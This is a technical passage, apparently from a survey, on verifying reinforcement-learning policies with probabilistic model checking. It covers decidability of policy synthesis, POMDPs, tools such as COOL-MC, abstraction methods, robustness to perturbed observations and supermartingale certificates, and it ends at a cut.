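- In bounded PCTL, every "until" has a step bound. Chakraborty and Katoen show that a satisfiable formula has a finite tree as a model, with depth and branching limited by the formula. With "next" as the only temporal operator, the problem is PSPACE-complete.
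- Křetínský and Rotar study formulas built from "eventually" and "always". If "always" is the outermost operator and the formula has a finite model, it has one with no more states than the length of the formula.

A conjunction of formulas of this last kind can fall outside the decidable cases, because the 2025 undecidability proof uses only these operators and also covers finite models.

### One policy for the whole formula

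Policy synthesis starts from a given MDP, so only the policy is unknown. The same policy must meet every threshold in the formula, which model checking does not require.

In the running example, suppose that the agent should often finish at once and seldom do harm:

P(X done) ≥ 0.85 ∧ P(F harm) ≤ 0.05.

"Act" meets the first requirement and "check" meets the second. A policy that chooses "act" with probability q at the first step finishes at that step with probability 0.8 + 0.1q, so q must be at least 0.5. The first step does harm with probability 0.1q, so q must also be at most 0.5. At q = 0.5, the first step already reaches the 5% bound, so no later step may add risk. The only solution is to toss a fair coin at the first step and choose "check" from then on, which requires both randomness and memory. Tossing the coin at every step, as the learned policy does when h = 1, exceeds the 5% bound.

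Once policies may have memory, synthesis becomes undecidable. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006), in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, proved it Σ¹₁-hard, again by simulating counter machines. Their MDP lets the policy choose the counter values, and the formula checks that successive values fit together. To compare two values I and J, they arrange the transitions so that a certain event has probability

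(1/4 + 2^−(I+4)) + (1/4 − 2^−(J+4)),

which equals 1/2 exactly when I = J. One threshold of the form "= 1/2" therefore tests whether two integers of any size are equal. Their full proof uses 5/8 for convenience, and any constant strictly between 0 and 1 would work.

The problem remains undecidable for policies with finite but unbounded memory. A search can still enumerate these policies, check the finite chain that each one induces, and stop at the first one that works. If none works, the search never ends.

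Synthesis is also easier when the probability thresholds are 0 or 1. Brázdil and colleagues show that synthesizing deterministic policies with memory is EXPTIME-complete if the formula uses only "eventually with probability 1", "eventually with positive probability" and "always with probability 1". *Strategy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes and Branching-Time Logics* (Brázdil and Forejt, 2007) gives an exponential-time method for another qualitative fragment.

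Adding "always with positive probability" can require infinite memory. Brázdil and colleagues use a requirement like the formula with only infinite models. With positive probability, the system must run forever while stopping always remains possible. In their example, the policy repeatedly chooses between a risky and a safe option. Either option adds a point with probability 3/4. Otherwise, the safe option subtracts a point and the risky one stops the system. A policy that takes the risky option only when its score is zero has a 2/3 probability of never stopping, and stopping always remains possible. But this policy must keep track of a score that can grow without limit, and no policy with finite memory meets the requirement.

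Synthesis is decidable for memoryless policies, and NP-complete if the policies must also be deterministic. Randomised memoryless policies can need irrational probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues construct an objective that requires three unknown probabilities to have pairwise products of 1/2, so each must be 1/√2. They use the same idea to show that synthesis for these policies is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given integer. That problem is in PSPACE, but its exact complexity is a long-standing open question.

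*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) studies a logic between these extremes. Its formulas impose a step-bounded requirement at every moment, such as "from every state the run visits, the chance of reaching a good state within five steps is at least 0.95". They can also compare two probabilities.

| Policies allowed | PCTL objectives | Step-bounded requirement at every moment |
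|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Memoryless, randomised | In EXPTIME | In PSPACE |
| With memory, deterministic | Undecidable | Decidable in doubly exponential time |
| With memory, randomised | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Brázdil and colleagues gave a PSPACE upper bound for PCTL objectives with memoryless randomised policies. Bordais and colleagues traced that claim to its source and found a proof only of an EXPTIME bound. Synthesis with memory is also undecidable for the hyperproperty logics covered later.

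### Policies that see only part of the state

So far the policy has had access to the whole state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it chooses each action based only on its past actions and observations. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP by finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a function T, where T(o, q | q′, a) is the probability that action a in state q′ produces observation o and leads to state q.

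A belief is a probability distribution b over the states, and it contains everything that the past reveals about the current state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state q is

Σ b(q′) · T(o, q | q′, a), summed over all states q′,

divided by the total of these sums over all q. Suppose that half of all requests are malicious, and that a scan raises a warning for 80% of malicious requests and 20% of harmless ones. After one warning, the belief that the request is malicious is 0.8, and after two it is about 0.94. Beliefs turn a POMDP into an MDP that the policy fully observes, but this MDP can have infinitely many states.

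The basic undecidability result concerns an even simpler device, the probabilistic finite automaton. It has finitely many states, a starting distribution, a set of accepting states, and one matrix of transition probabilities for each letter of an alphabet. It reads a word letter by letter, moving at random according to each letter's matrix. The probability that it accepts the word is the probability that it ends in an accepting state. The emptiness problem is to decide whether it accepts any word with probability above a threshold such as 1/2.

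No algorithm solves this problem. Rote (2024) presents three proofs in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, one of them by reduction from Post's correspondence problem, which is also undecidable. In Post's problem, we are given a list of pairs of strings and must decide whether we can choose a sequence of one or more pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together match the second strings joined together. For example, (1, 12) followed by (23, 3) gives 123 both ways.

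In outline, the automaton's letters are the pairs, so a word is a proposed solution. Reading the word produces two probabilities, x and y, whose digits spell out the two joined texts. An automaton that combines them accepts with probability p = 1/2 + (x − y)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when the texts agree. A second automaton runs two independent copies of this one and accepts if exactly one of them accepts. Its acceptance probability is 2p(1 − p), which equals 1/2 when p = 1/2 and is lower otherwise. Adding a small bonus, which shrinks so quickly with each letter that it never makes up for a mismatch, raises this probability above 1/2 exactly for the solutions of the puzzle.

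The emptiness problem is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with 7 states and 5 letters, when only the starting distribution varies. Rote (2024) constructs this automaton in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*.

The automaton problem becomes one about policies if the letters are actions and every observation is the same, so that the policy learns nothing. An added action, "stop", leads to "target" from accepting states and to "fail" from all others. A deterministic policy is then a word followed by "stop". A randomised policy is a mixture of such words, so its probability of reaching "target" exceeds 1/2 only if that of some word does. Some policy therefore satisfies P(F target) > 1/2 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. So synthesis under partial observation is undecidable even for one threshold without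 nesting. When the policy sees the state, linear programming solves the same problem. The argument needs policies with unbounded memory, because the words can be arbitrarily long. If the memory size is fixed, finitely many numbers describe the policy, and the question reduces to a decidable problem about polynomial inequalities.

Approximation doesn't help in general. Fijalkow and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in a POMDP, even to within 1/3. PRISM and Storm still calculate valid lower and upper bounds on this probability, but the gap between them may never close. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) reports that deciding whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1 is EXPTIME-complete, but that no algorithm can decide whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1.

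Fijalkow and colleagues also note that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of staying safe forever in any POMDP, and therefore the lowest probability of harm under any policy. No algorithm can approximate the highest probability of harm in general, because it is a maximum reachability probability. A verifier can instead calculate the highest probability of harm over policies that see the whole state. This is a valid upper bound, because such policies can ignore the extra information, but it may be much too high.

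Researchers have recently looked for classes of POMDPs that avoid these limits. Fijalkow and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate reachability probabilities to any precision if the current state, action and observation always determine the next state. The number of possible current states, given the actions and observations so far, then never grows. The example with the scan belongs to this class as long as the request's type never changes. So do models in which the policy runs in one of several known environments, each with a given prior probability, but is not told which. Another class is revealing POMDPs, in which the observations almost surely reveal the exact state at some point. For these POMDPs and a broad range of long-run requirements, an algorithm can decide whether some policy meets a given requirement with probability 1.

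### What this means for a trained policy

None of these results prevents a verifier from checking the induced chain of an existing policy. If the policy has finite memory, the verifier includes the memory in the state. For example, the chain for the policy that tosses a coin once and then always checks has two versions of "ready", one for the first step and one for later steps. A policy that receives only observations is no harder to check, because the verifier's model contains the full state. The chain runs over actual states and memory contents, so the verifier doesn't have to calculate a belief.

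These limits matter when a policy fails the check and its developers want to know whether another policy would pass. They can retrain and check again. A policy that passes answers the question and also proves that the specification is consistent, because the chain it induces is a model of the specification. Repeated failure does not prove that no such policy exists, and for PCTL objectives in general, no algorithm can decide whether one does. The developers can get a definite answer by restricting the search, for example to memoryless policies.

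Checking a policy with unbounded memory can also be difficult, because the induced chain may be infinite, as it is for the policy that keeps a score. A language-model agent with a limited context window has finitely many possible memory contents, but far too many to list.

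## Checking a neural policy in a finite model

The PCTL algorithm needs a model with explicit states and transition probabilities, but a trained network is only a list of weights. A tool must therefore first combine the network with a known model of its environment. The simplest method, enumeration, runs the network once in every state that the policy can reach. An environment can have too many states to visit, or infinitely many, so interval abstraction and predicate abstraction treat whole sets of states at once.

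### Enumerating the reachable states

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool of the same name that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. The user supplies an MDP written in PRISM's modelling language, a trained policy and a PCTL formula. Starting in the initial state, COOL-MC queries the network for an action and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. This produces the induced Markov chain, limited to the states the policy can reach, and Storm calculates the probability on it.

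COOL-MC needs only the network's output in each state, so the network's size and architecture affect only the time per query. The verified policy also includes the code around the network. For example, Gross explains that when the network picks an action that isn't available in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. The verification result holds only if the deployed system does the same.

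On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, the tool gave these sizes and times for networks that choose one action per state:

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Seconds to build | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 | about 0 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| Crazy Climber (video game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 | about 0 |
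| James Bond (video game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | failed |

Building the chain takes most of the time. How much smaller the chain is than the MDP depends on the task. The taxi policy reaches 3% of the states, while the collision-avoidance policy on the smaller grid reaches 93%. Even in the second case, the chain has only a quarter of the MDP's transitions, because each state keeps one action. Storm could therefore check this chain, although it ran out of memory on the whole MDP. On the larger grid, the chain was also too big.

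The taxi policy completed two jobs with probability 1 and never ran out of fuel. The frozen lake policy fell into the water with probability 0.18. No policy can reach the goal with probability above 0.822, so this one is about as good as any policy can be. Storm's results for individual states also show that the danger is at a single cell of the grid.

A policy can have a failure probability of 0 without ever reaching its goal. Gross and colleagues verified five small open language models as policies on the same frozen lake. Four fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, and the fifth, Mistral 7B, never did. But its chain had only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven cells, so it never reached the goal either. The models are weak by current standards, and the more lasting finding is how long verification took. Querying the language model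 took most of the time, and one small reasoning model needed more than four hours for 17 states. The random seeds were also fixed so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. With other seeds the policy might choose differently, and the result would no longer apply.

Enumeration covers only the states that the policy can reach in the given model. In Gross's experiments with networks whose weights a language model wrote, six taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks in a model with a third job. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two failed in states that come after the second job, which the first check did not cover.

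The same experiments show why the share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for model checking. One requirement was that the taxi complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. A network that chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states met this requirement with probability 0. Two networks that chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states completed both jobs with probability 1, because they made their mistakes in states that did not affect the outcome.

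A verified probability does not show that a policy chooses its actions for good reasons. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy on an MDP built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy reached the highest survival probability possible in this model. But when Gross removed individual inputs and measured how the policy's behaviour changed, he found that it relied mostly on earlier doses rather than on the patient's changing condition. Such a policy may fail on patients who differ from those in the records.

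### Policies that choose at random

The original version of COOL-MC handled a random policy by always following its most likely action. Gross and Spieker instead follow every action with positive probability and weight the transitions accordingly, which gives the true induced chain. They compared both versions with a check of the whole MDP, which gives the highest probability that any policy can produce:

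| Property | Most likely action only | Actual random policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 0.7 (2.5 s) | 0.7 (11 s) | 1 (0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: collide | 0 (146 s) | 1 (1,313 s) | 1 (0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collide in under 100 steps | 0.84 (1.5 s) | 0.84 (1,325 s) | 1 (2.0 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0 when the true probability is 1. If the game has no time limit, even a tiny chance of a bad action is enough to make a collision certain, because in a finite chain a collision that always remains possible eventually happens.

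For all three properties, checking the whole MDP was more than a hundred times faster than checking the random policy, because Storm did not have to query a network. The random policies also reached exactly as many states as the whole MDP has. Networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives an action probability 0, so such a policy can take any available action. Checking the whole MDP first therefore makes sense if it fits in memory, although a failed check there is only weak evidence about the network. In Freeway, for example, some policy always crosses the road, while the trained one succeeds 70% of the time.

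### Why a region of inputs is harder than one state

Enumeration stops working when there are too many states to query individually. The alternative is to ask one question about many states, such as whether the network ever chooses "act" when the fuel level is below four, but this is much harder to answer than a query about a single state.

Most networks in this field are ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs relu(z) = max(0, z). Running the network at one state takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. But deciding whether any input in a region leads to a given output is NP-hard, a result that Marzari and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017).

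A short construction shows why. Suppose that the state consists of yes-or-no variables x₁, x₂ and so on, each 0 or 1. Take a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Deciding whether some choice of values meets every condition on such a list is a classic NP-complete problem, known as 3-SAT. One neuron can test one condition. For this example it is

relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃),

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Let V be the sum of these neurons, which counts the failed conditions. Give the action "act" the score −V and "check" the constant score −1/2. The network then chooses "act" exactly when all conditions hold. An efficient method for deciding whether this network ever chooses "act" would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, additional neurons can penalise those values, so the problem stays hard.

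The difficulty comes from the kink in relu. If a neuron's sum z is positive throughout the region, the neuron outputs z, and if z is negative throughout, it outputs 0. Both cases are linear and easy to handle. If z changes sign within the region, both cases have to be considered, and n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Instead of checking every combination, verifiers can calculate rough bounds on the outputs and split the region if the bounds are too loose to decide the question. Marzari and colleagues note that this can take exponentially many splits in the worst case. But fewer neurons change sign within smaller regions, so many practical questions are easier than the worst case.

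### Interval abstraction

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify policies that choose actions probabilistically in environments with continuous variables such as position and speed. They assume each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Their method takes the network, equations for the environment, a region of starting states, a set of failure states and a number of steps k. It returns an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps, valid for every starting state in the region.

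1. Split the current region into pieces until the probability of each action varies by at most a chosen amount within each piece.
2. For each piece, calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action.
3. For each piece and action, calculate a region that contains every state to which the action can lead.
4. Repeat this for the new regions, up to k steps. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number.
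5. Solve the interval MDP by value iteration, always taking the piece and the probabilities that make failure most likely.

The second step is where the NP-hard question arises. The network gives each action j a score zⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

pⱼ = e^zⱼ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …).

An optimisation program finds the highest and lowest values of each score over the piece, using a yes-or-no variable for each neuron to record which side of the kink the neuron is on. The upper bound on pⱼ then combines the highest score for action j with the lowest scores for the other actions.

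The bounds can be pessimistic because the actions' extreme scores may occur in different states. Suppose two actions each have scores between 0 and 1. The method bounds the probability of each action between 0.27 and 0.73. But if the two scores are equal in every state, the true probability is 0.5 everywhere.

Grouping states loses information too. If an abstraction of the running example put h = 0 and h = 1 into one region, the policy's probability of choosing "act" in "ready" would lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The worst case is 0.5 every time, which gives a harm probability of 1/18, or about 0.056. This figure is exact for h = 1 but almost twice the true value for h = 0. The whole region would therefore fail the 5% bound, although half of it satisfies it. Splitting the region by the value of h would fix this.

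Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The three tasks were to keep a ball bouncing with a paddle, keep a car from running into the one ahead of it, and balance a pole upright. The researchers varied the shapes of the regions, the precision, and whether the program could reuse an earlier region that contained a new one.

| Task | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
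|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting region | 20 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | 0 to 0.63 | 30 to 111 |
| Car following another | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29 to 176 |
| Balancing a pole | 6 | 0.057 | 69 to 71 |

The ranges come from applying different settings to the same policy, so they reflect the method's imprecision, not differences in behaviour. For the large starting region of the bouncing ball, rectangles with reuse gave a bound of 0.63 and octagons gave 0. The true failure probability is therefore 0, and the bound of 0.63 is due entirely to the rectangles. Without reuse, rectangles gave a bound of 0.006 but took 91 minutes instead of 30.

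A high bound therefore doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. The method gives no matching lower bound, so a user can only try again with finer pieces. The other main limit is the number of steps the method can check. A guarantee for six or seven steps doesn't cover later ones, and the horizons in the table are mostly the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. Most of the running time went into building the abstraction.

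### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction can prove a policy safe or unsafe, with no limit on the number of steps. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, apply it to environments whose variables are bounded integers. The environment may have random outcomes and may leave some choices open. The policy must be a ReLU network that picks one action per state. The user gives a condition for starting states, a condition for unsafe states, and a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

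A predicate is a condition on the variables, such as x + y ≤ 1. An abstract state consists of all real states that give the same answers to a list of predicates. At first the list has only one entry, the condition for unsafe states, so there are at most two abstract states. The algorithm then runs in a loop:

1. Build the abstract model under the policy. A transition belongs to it if at least one real state in the abstract state can make that transition with the action that the network chooses there. A constraint solver searches for such a state, which again means reasoning about the network over a region.
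2. Find the abstract starting state and the open choices that make an unsafe state most likely. If this probability is within the bound, stop and report that the policy is safe. The abstract model allows everything that the real system can do, so the real probability cannot be higher.
3. Otherwise, the starting state and choices form an abstract counterexample. Test whether it is real by collecting its most likely paths to an unsafe state until their total probability exceeds the bound, and checking whether the real system can follow these paths from a single starting state. If it can, stop and report that the policy is unsafe.
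4. If the test fails, add predicates that separate the real states whose grouping caused the problem, and return to the first step.

The loop always ends with a correct answer, because every refinement separates some real states that were grouped together, and there are only finitely many states. In the worst case, the abstraction becomes as detailed as the real system.

Counterexamples can be spurious because each abstract transition needs only one real state to support it, and successive transitions may rely on different real states. Vinzent and colleagues distinguish four causes:

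- The environment cannot follow one of the paths under any policy, because the real states that support one step are not those that the previous step reaches.
- The environment could follow the path, but in a state along the way the network would choose a different action.
- The environment can follow each path, but only from different starting states, so their probabilities do not add up.
- The environment could follow the paths from one starting state, but the network's choices allow them only from different ones.

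Adding up the probabilities of paths from different starting states can make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0.1, and one abstract starting state covers x = 0 and x = 1. Two paths to an unsafe state each have probability 0.08, but the first occurs only from x = 0 and the second only from x = 1. The abstract model adds these probabilities to get 0.16, although the true probability is 0.08 from either start. Adding the predicate x ≤ 0 separates the two starting states. If the error instead comes from the network's choice of action, the new predicates approximate the boundary between states where the network picks different actions.

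The algorithm tests the environment first because checks that involve the network take longer. Its last test is stricter than necessary, since it looks for a single starting state from which the network allows every path in a selected set. This test can miss a real counterexample, but the algorithm then refines the model and continues, so the final answer is still correct.

The program can also narrow down the probability itself from above and below by repeating the search with different bounds. Vinzent and colleagues tried this on 32 combinations of a planning task and a network with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The tasks were stacking blocks that may drop onto the table, sliding the tiles of a puzzle, and driving a truck that may lose packages. Each run had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

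The program completed 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of them, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 0.95. In the other six, it was between 0.17 and 0.41, and the program bounded it to within 0.04. Running time rose steeply with network size. With four blocks, a network with layers of 16 neurons took 18 seconds and one with layers of 64 took about two hours. Five of the unfinished cases ended with an interval narrower than 0.3, but other intervals were nearly uninformative. For all four truck policies, for example, the program showed only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1.

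The lower bound on risk was at least 0.1 in every case, so none of these policies was close to safe. The experiments therefore show that the method can measure substantial risks, but they do not show whether it can certify a policy with a risk of one in a thousand.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried to avoid abstraction by encoding the network in the model as a component that computes the neurons' values in internal steps. They ran five probabilistic model checkers on the result, including Storm and PRISM. Storm solved one case in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 seconds for predicate abstraction. All other attempts by the five checkers ran out of time or memory. The comparison does not include COOL-MC, which keeps the network outside the model and only queries it for actions. Vinzent and colleagues consider the full state spaces too large to enumerate, but they did not test how many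 states each policy reaches.

### Sensitivity to perturbed observations

So far, the network has received correct information about the state. But a sensor may be inaccurate, or somebody may tamper with its readings. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses PCTL to measure how much incorrect readings matter for a particular requirement.

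One method measures a policy's sensitivity to altered observations by calculating the probability of an event, such as a collision, in two chains and taking the difference. The first is the ordinary induced chain. In the second, the network receives altered observations while the environment continues from the true state. Total reward would be a cruder measure because it does not show which requirement the alteration affects.

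A small difference for one kind of alteration doesn't prove the policy is robust, because another kind might have a larger effect. To cover every alteration of one input up to a fixed size, the method collects all the actions the network might choose in each reachable state. The result is an MDP instead of a chain, and the highest and lowest probabilities over its policies bound the effect of every such alteration. The MDP needs more memory than a single chain, but the method still evaluates the network on only finitely many inputs because the states consist of integers.

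Sensitivity to altered inputs depended strongly on the requirement being checked. For a taxi policy, altering one input raised the worst-case probability of one kind of failure from 0 to 0.44 but left the probability of another kind at 0. Further training on altered observations removed the policy's measured sensitivity to the alteration used in training, but made it more sensitive to changes in its other inputs. A check after such retraining therefore has to cover all the inputs again.

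## Continuous states and imperfect environment models

COOL-MC builds an induced chain by visiting its states one at a time, which works only if the policy can reach finitely many states. But a pendulum's angle or a car's speed can take any value in a range, and one random gust can lead to infinitely many next states. Computers store these values with finitely many digits, but two 32-bit variables still have about 10¹⁹ combinations. Checking a grid of states isn't a proof by itself, because the policy may behave differently between the grid points. Interval abstraction covers whole regions, but its guarantees hold only for a fixed number of steps.

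### Reachability without a time limit

No algorithm can fill this gap in general, even when nothing is random. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, study a ReLU network N that steers a system P, which control engineers call the plant. The state changes by the rule

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, N(xₖ₋₁)),

and the question is whether any starting state in a given region ever leads to a target region. This is undecidable even if the plant does nothing except adopt the network's output as the next state.

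Their proof again uses a machine with two counters. The state holds the current line of the machine's program and the two counters, and one pass through the network carries out one instruction. A ReLU neuron can lower a counter c without going below zero by computing relu(c − 1). For whole numbers, relu(1 − relu(m − n) − relu(n − m)) is 1 if m = n and 0 otherwise, so the network can identify the current line and apply only that instruction. The system reaches the "stop" line exactly when the machine halts. Six hidden layers with whole-number weights are enough. Keeping the state within a bounded region would not make the problem decidable either. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an older undecidability result for networks whose neurons only output values between 0 and 1.

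For plants that follow simple enough rules, such as switching between several linear maps, an algorithm can calculate the region reachable after one step, two steps and so on. It will eventually detect any policy that can reach an unsafe state, but it may run forever on a safe policy without confirming that it is safe.

Practical tools mostly check a fixed time window instead. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. In one benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tool must show that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The tools calculate regions that contain every state the system could reach. Marzari and colleagues point out that such regions become looser as the time window grows.

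### A function that bounds the probability of harm

Certificates can give a guarantee with no time limit. In a finite model, a certificate is a list with one number per state. For continuous states, it has to be a formula or a network that gives a number V(x) for any state x. The reach-avoid supermartingale, which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced, certifies that P(¬unsafe U goal) ≥ p. A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average. For p below 1, the certificate is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

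- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

To see why this works, let Xₜ be the value of V after t steps of a run, with the value frozen as soon as the run reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Let Hₜ be the event that the run reaches an unsafe state within t steps without reaching the goal first.

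1. E[Xₜ] ≤ E[X₀] ≤ 1, because X never rises on average.
2. E[Xₜ] ≥ P(Hₜ) · 1/(1 − p), because X is never negative and is at least 1/(1 − p) when Hₜ occurs.
3. So P(Hₜ) ≤ 1 − p for every t, and therefore also over the whole infinite run.

The fixed decrease ε also ensures progress. X starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average, and cannot become negative, so it freezes after at most 1/ε steps on average. The run therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least p. The certificate does not cover what happens after the goal.

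In the running example, the 5% bound means p = 0.95 and 1/(1 − p) = 20. Let V be 1 for "ready", 0 for "done" and 20 for "harm". With h = 0, the expected value after a step from "ready" is

0.825 · 0 + 0.15 · 1 + 0.025 · 20 = 0.65,

so V falls by 0.35 and the certificate is valid. With h = 1, the expected value is 0.10 · 1 + 0.05 · 20 = 1.1, which is a rise. No other choice of V can succeed for h = 1, because the true harm probability of 1/18 exceeds the bound.

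### Training a certificate

Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. Earlier methods mostly searched among polynomials of low degree, while newer ones train a neural network to serve as V. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, start from a policy that reinforcement learning has already produced and alternate between a learner and a verifier:

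1. The learner trains V on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V violates a condition. It also adjusts the policy.
2. The verifier divides the state space into small cells and checks a stricter version of the conditions at the centre of each cell.
3. If a centre fails only the stricter version, the verifier splits the cell and tries again. If it violates an original condition, the verifier sends the failing points back to the learner as counterexamples.

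The stricter version relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L · d. Suppose that V, the environment and the policy have constants L_V, L_f and L_π. Moving the current state by τ then changes the value of V after the next step by at most τK, where

K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

The "+ 1" is there because the current state affects the next one directly as well as through the policy's action. At the centre of each cell, the verifier requires the expected next value of V to be more than τK below the lowest value of V in the cell. The decrease then holds at every point in the cell.

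If the loop finishes, its guarantee applies to the adjusted policy, which may differ from the one the developers supplied. If it runs out of time, it proves nothing about either policy.

High probabilities require very small cells. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, which makes L_V large. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In their worked example for p = 0.9999, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. They also compute tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants of networks. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid but loose bound, which their method lowers from 10 to 4 on a small example.

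The researchers compared the new method with their own implementation of the earlier approach, using policies and certificates with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Except in the last row of the table, a result counts only if at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes.

| System | State variables | Highest probability verified | Average time | Earlier approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
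| Linear system | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 s | 0.999 in 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 0.999999 | 175 s | failed at 0.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s | 0.8 in 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s | 0.8 in 252 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.999999 | 454 s | failed at 0.9 |
| Planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 s | failed at 0.8 |
| Preliminary test | 4 | 0.9999 | up to 90 min, 5 of 10 runs | not reported |

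These probabilities are far higher than those in the experiments with interval and predicate abstraction, and they hold with no time limit. The main obstacle is the number of state variables. A grid with 100 cells per variable has ten thousand cells for two variables and a trillion for six, and the car-following benchmark in the competition has six variables. The method also needs tuning. When Badings and colleagues supplied policies from four other training algorithms, most runs succeeded, but no single group of settings worked for every system.

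### Which temporal formulas have certificates

Reach-avoid is a single "until" formula. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extend certificates to probability bounds on any LTL formula, but not to the nested thresholds of PCTL. Henzinger and colleagues combine the system with an automaton that must visit accepting states infinitely often. They use one function to prove that the run stays inside a chosen region with probability at least p, and a second to prove that a run inside the region keeps returning to accepting states.

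Their automated search requires the environment, policy and certificate to be polynomials. They tested it on a point that moves along a line by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step and stops for good if it passes 100. The program proved in 27 seconds that the point visits the negative side infinitely often with probability at least 0.9999. Six formulas for this system took between 0.35 and 172 seconds. The method handles a much broader class of requirements than reach-avoid, but so far only on much simpler systems.

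A property can hold without having a certificate of this kind. A gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin falls into debt with probability 1, but the average time until then is infinite. If a non-negative function fell by ε at each step, that average would be finite, so no such function exists. In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such a system satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1, one of their certificates always exists. For lower probabilities, certificates exist for bounds as close to the true value as desired. They have not yet shown this for continuous states, and the existence of a certificate does not guarantee an algorithm that finds it.

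Reinforcement learning may help with the search for a certificate, because many training methods already estimate a similar function. The value U(s) of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If the reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, then outside the goal U(s) = γ · E[U(next state)]. So U rises on average on the way to the goal, and 1/(1 − γ) − U falls, as a certificate should. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1. Its experiments used exact values on a small grid world, so they don't show whether a neural network's approximate values would pass the check.

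Similar functions, discussed later, can also certify some properties that compare runs.

### When the model is wrong

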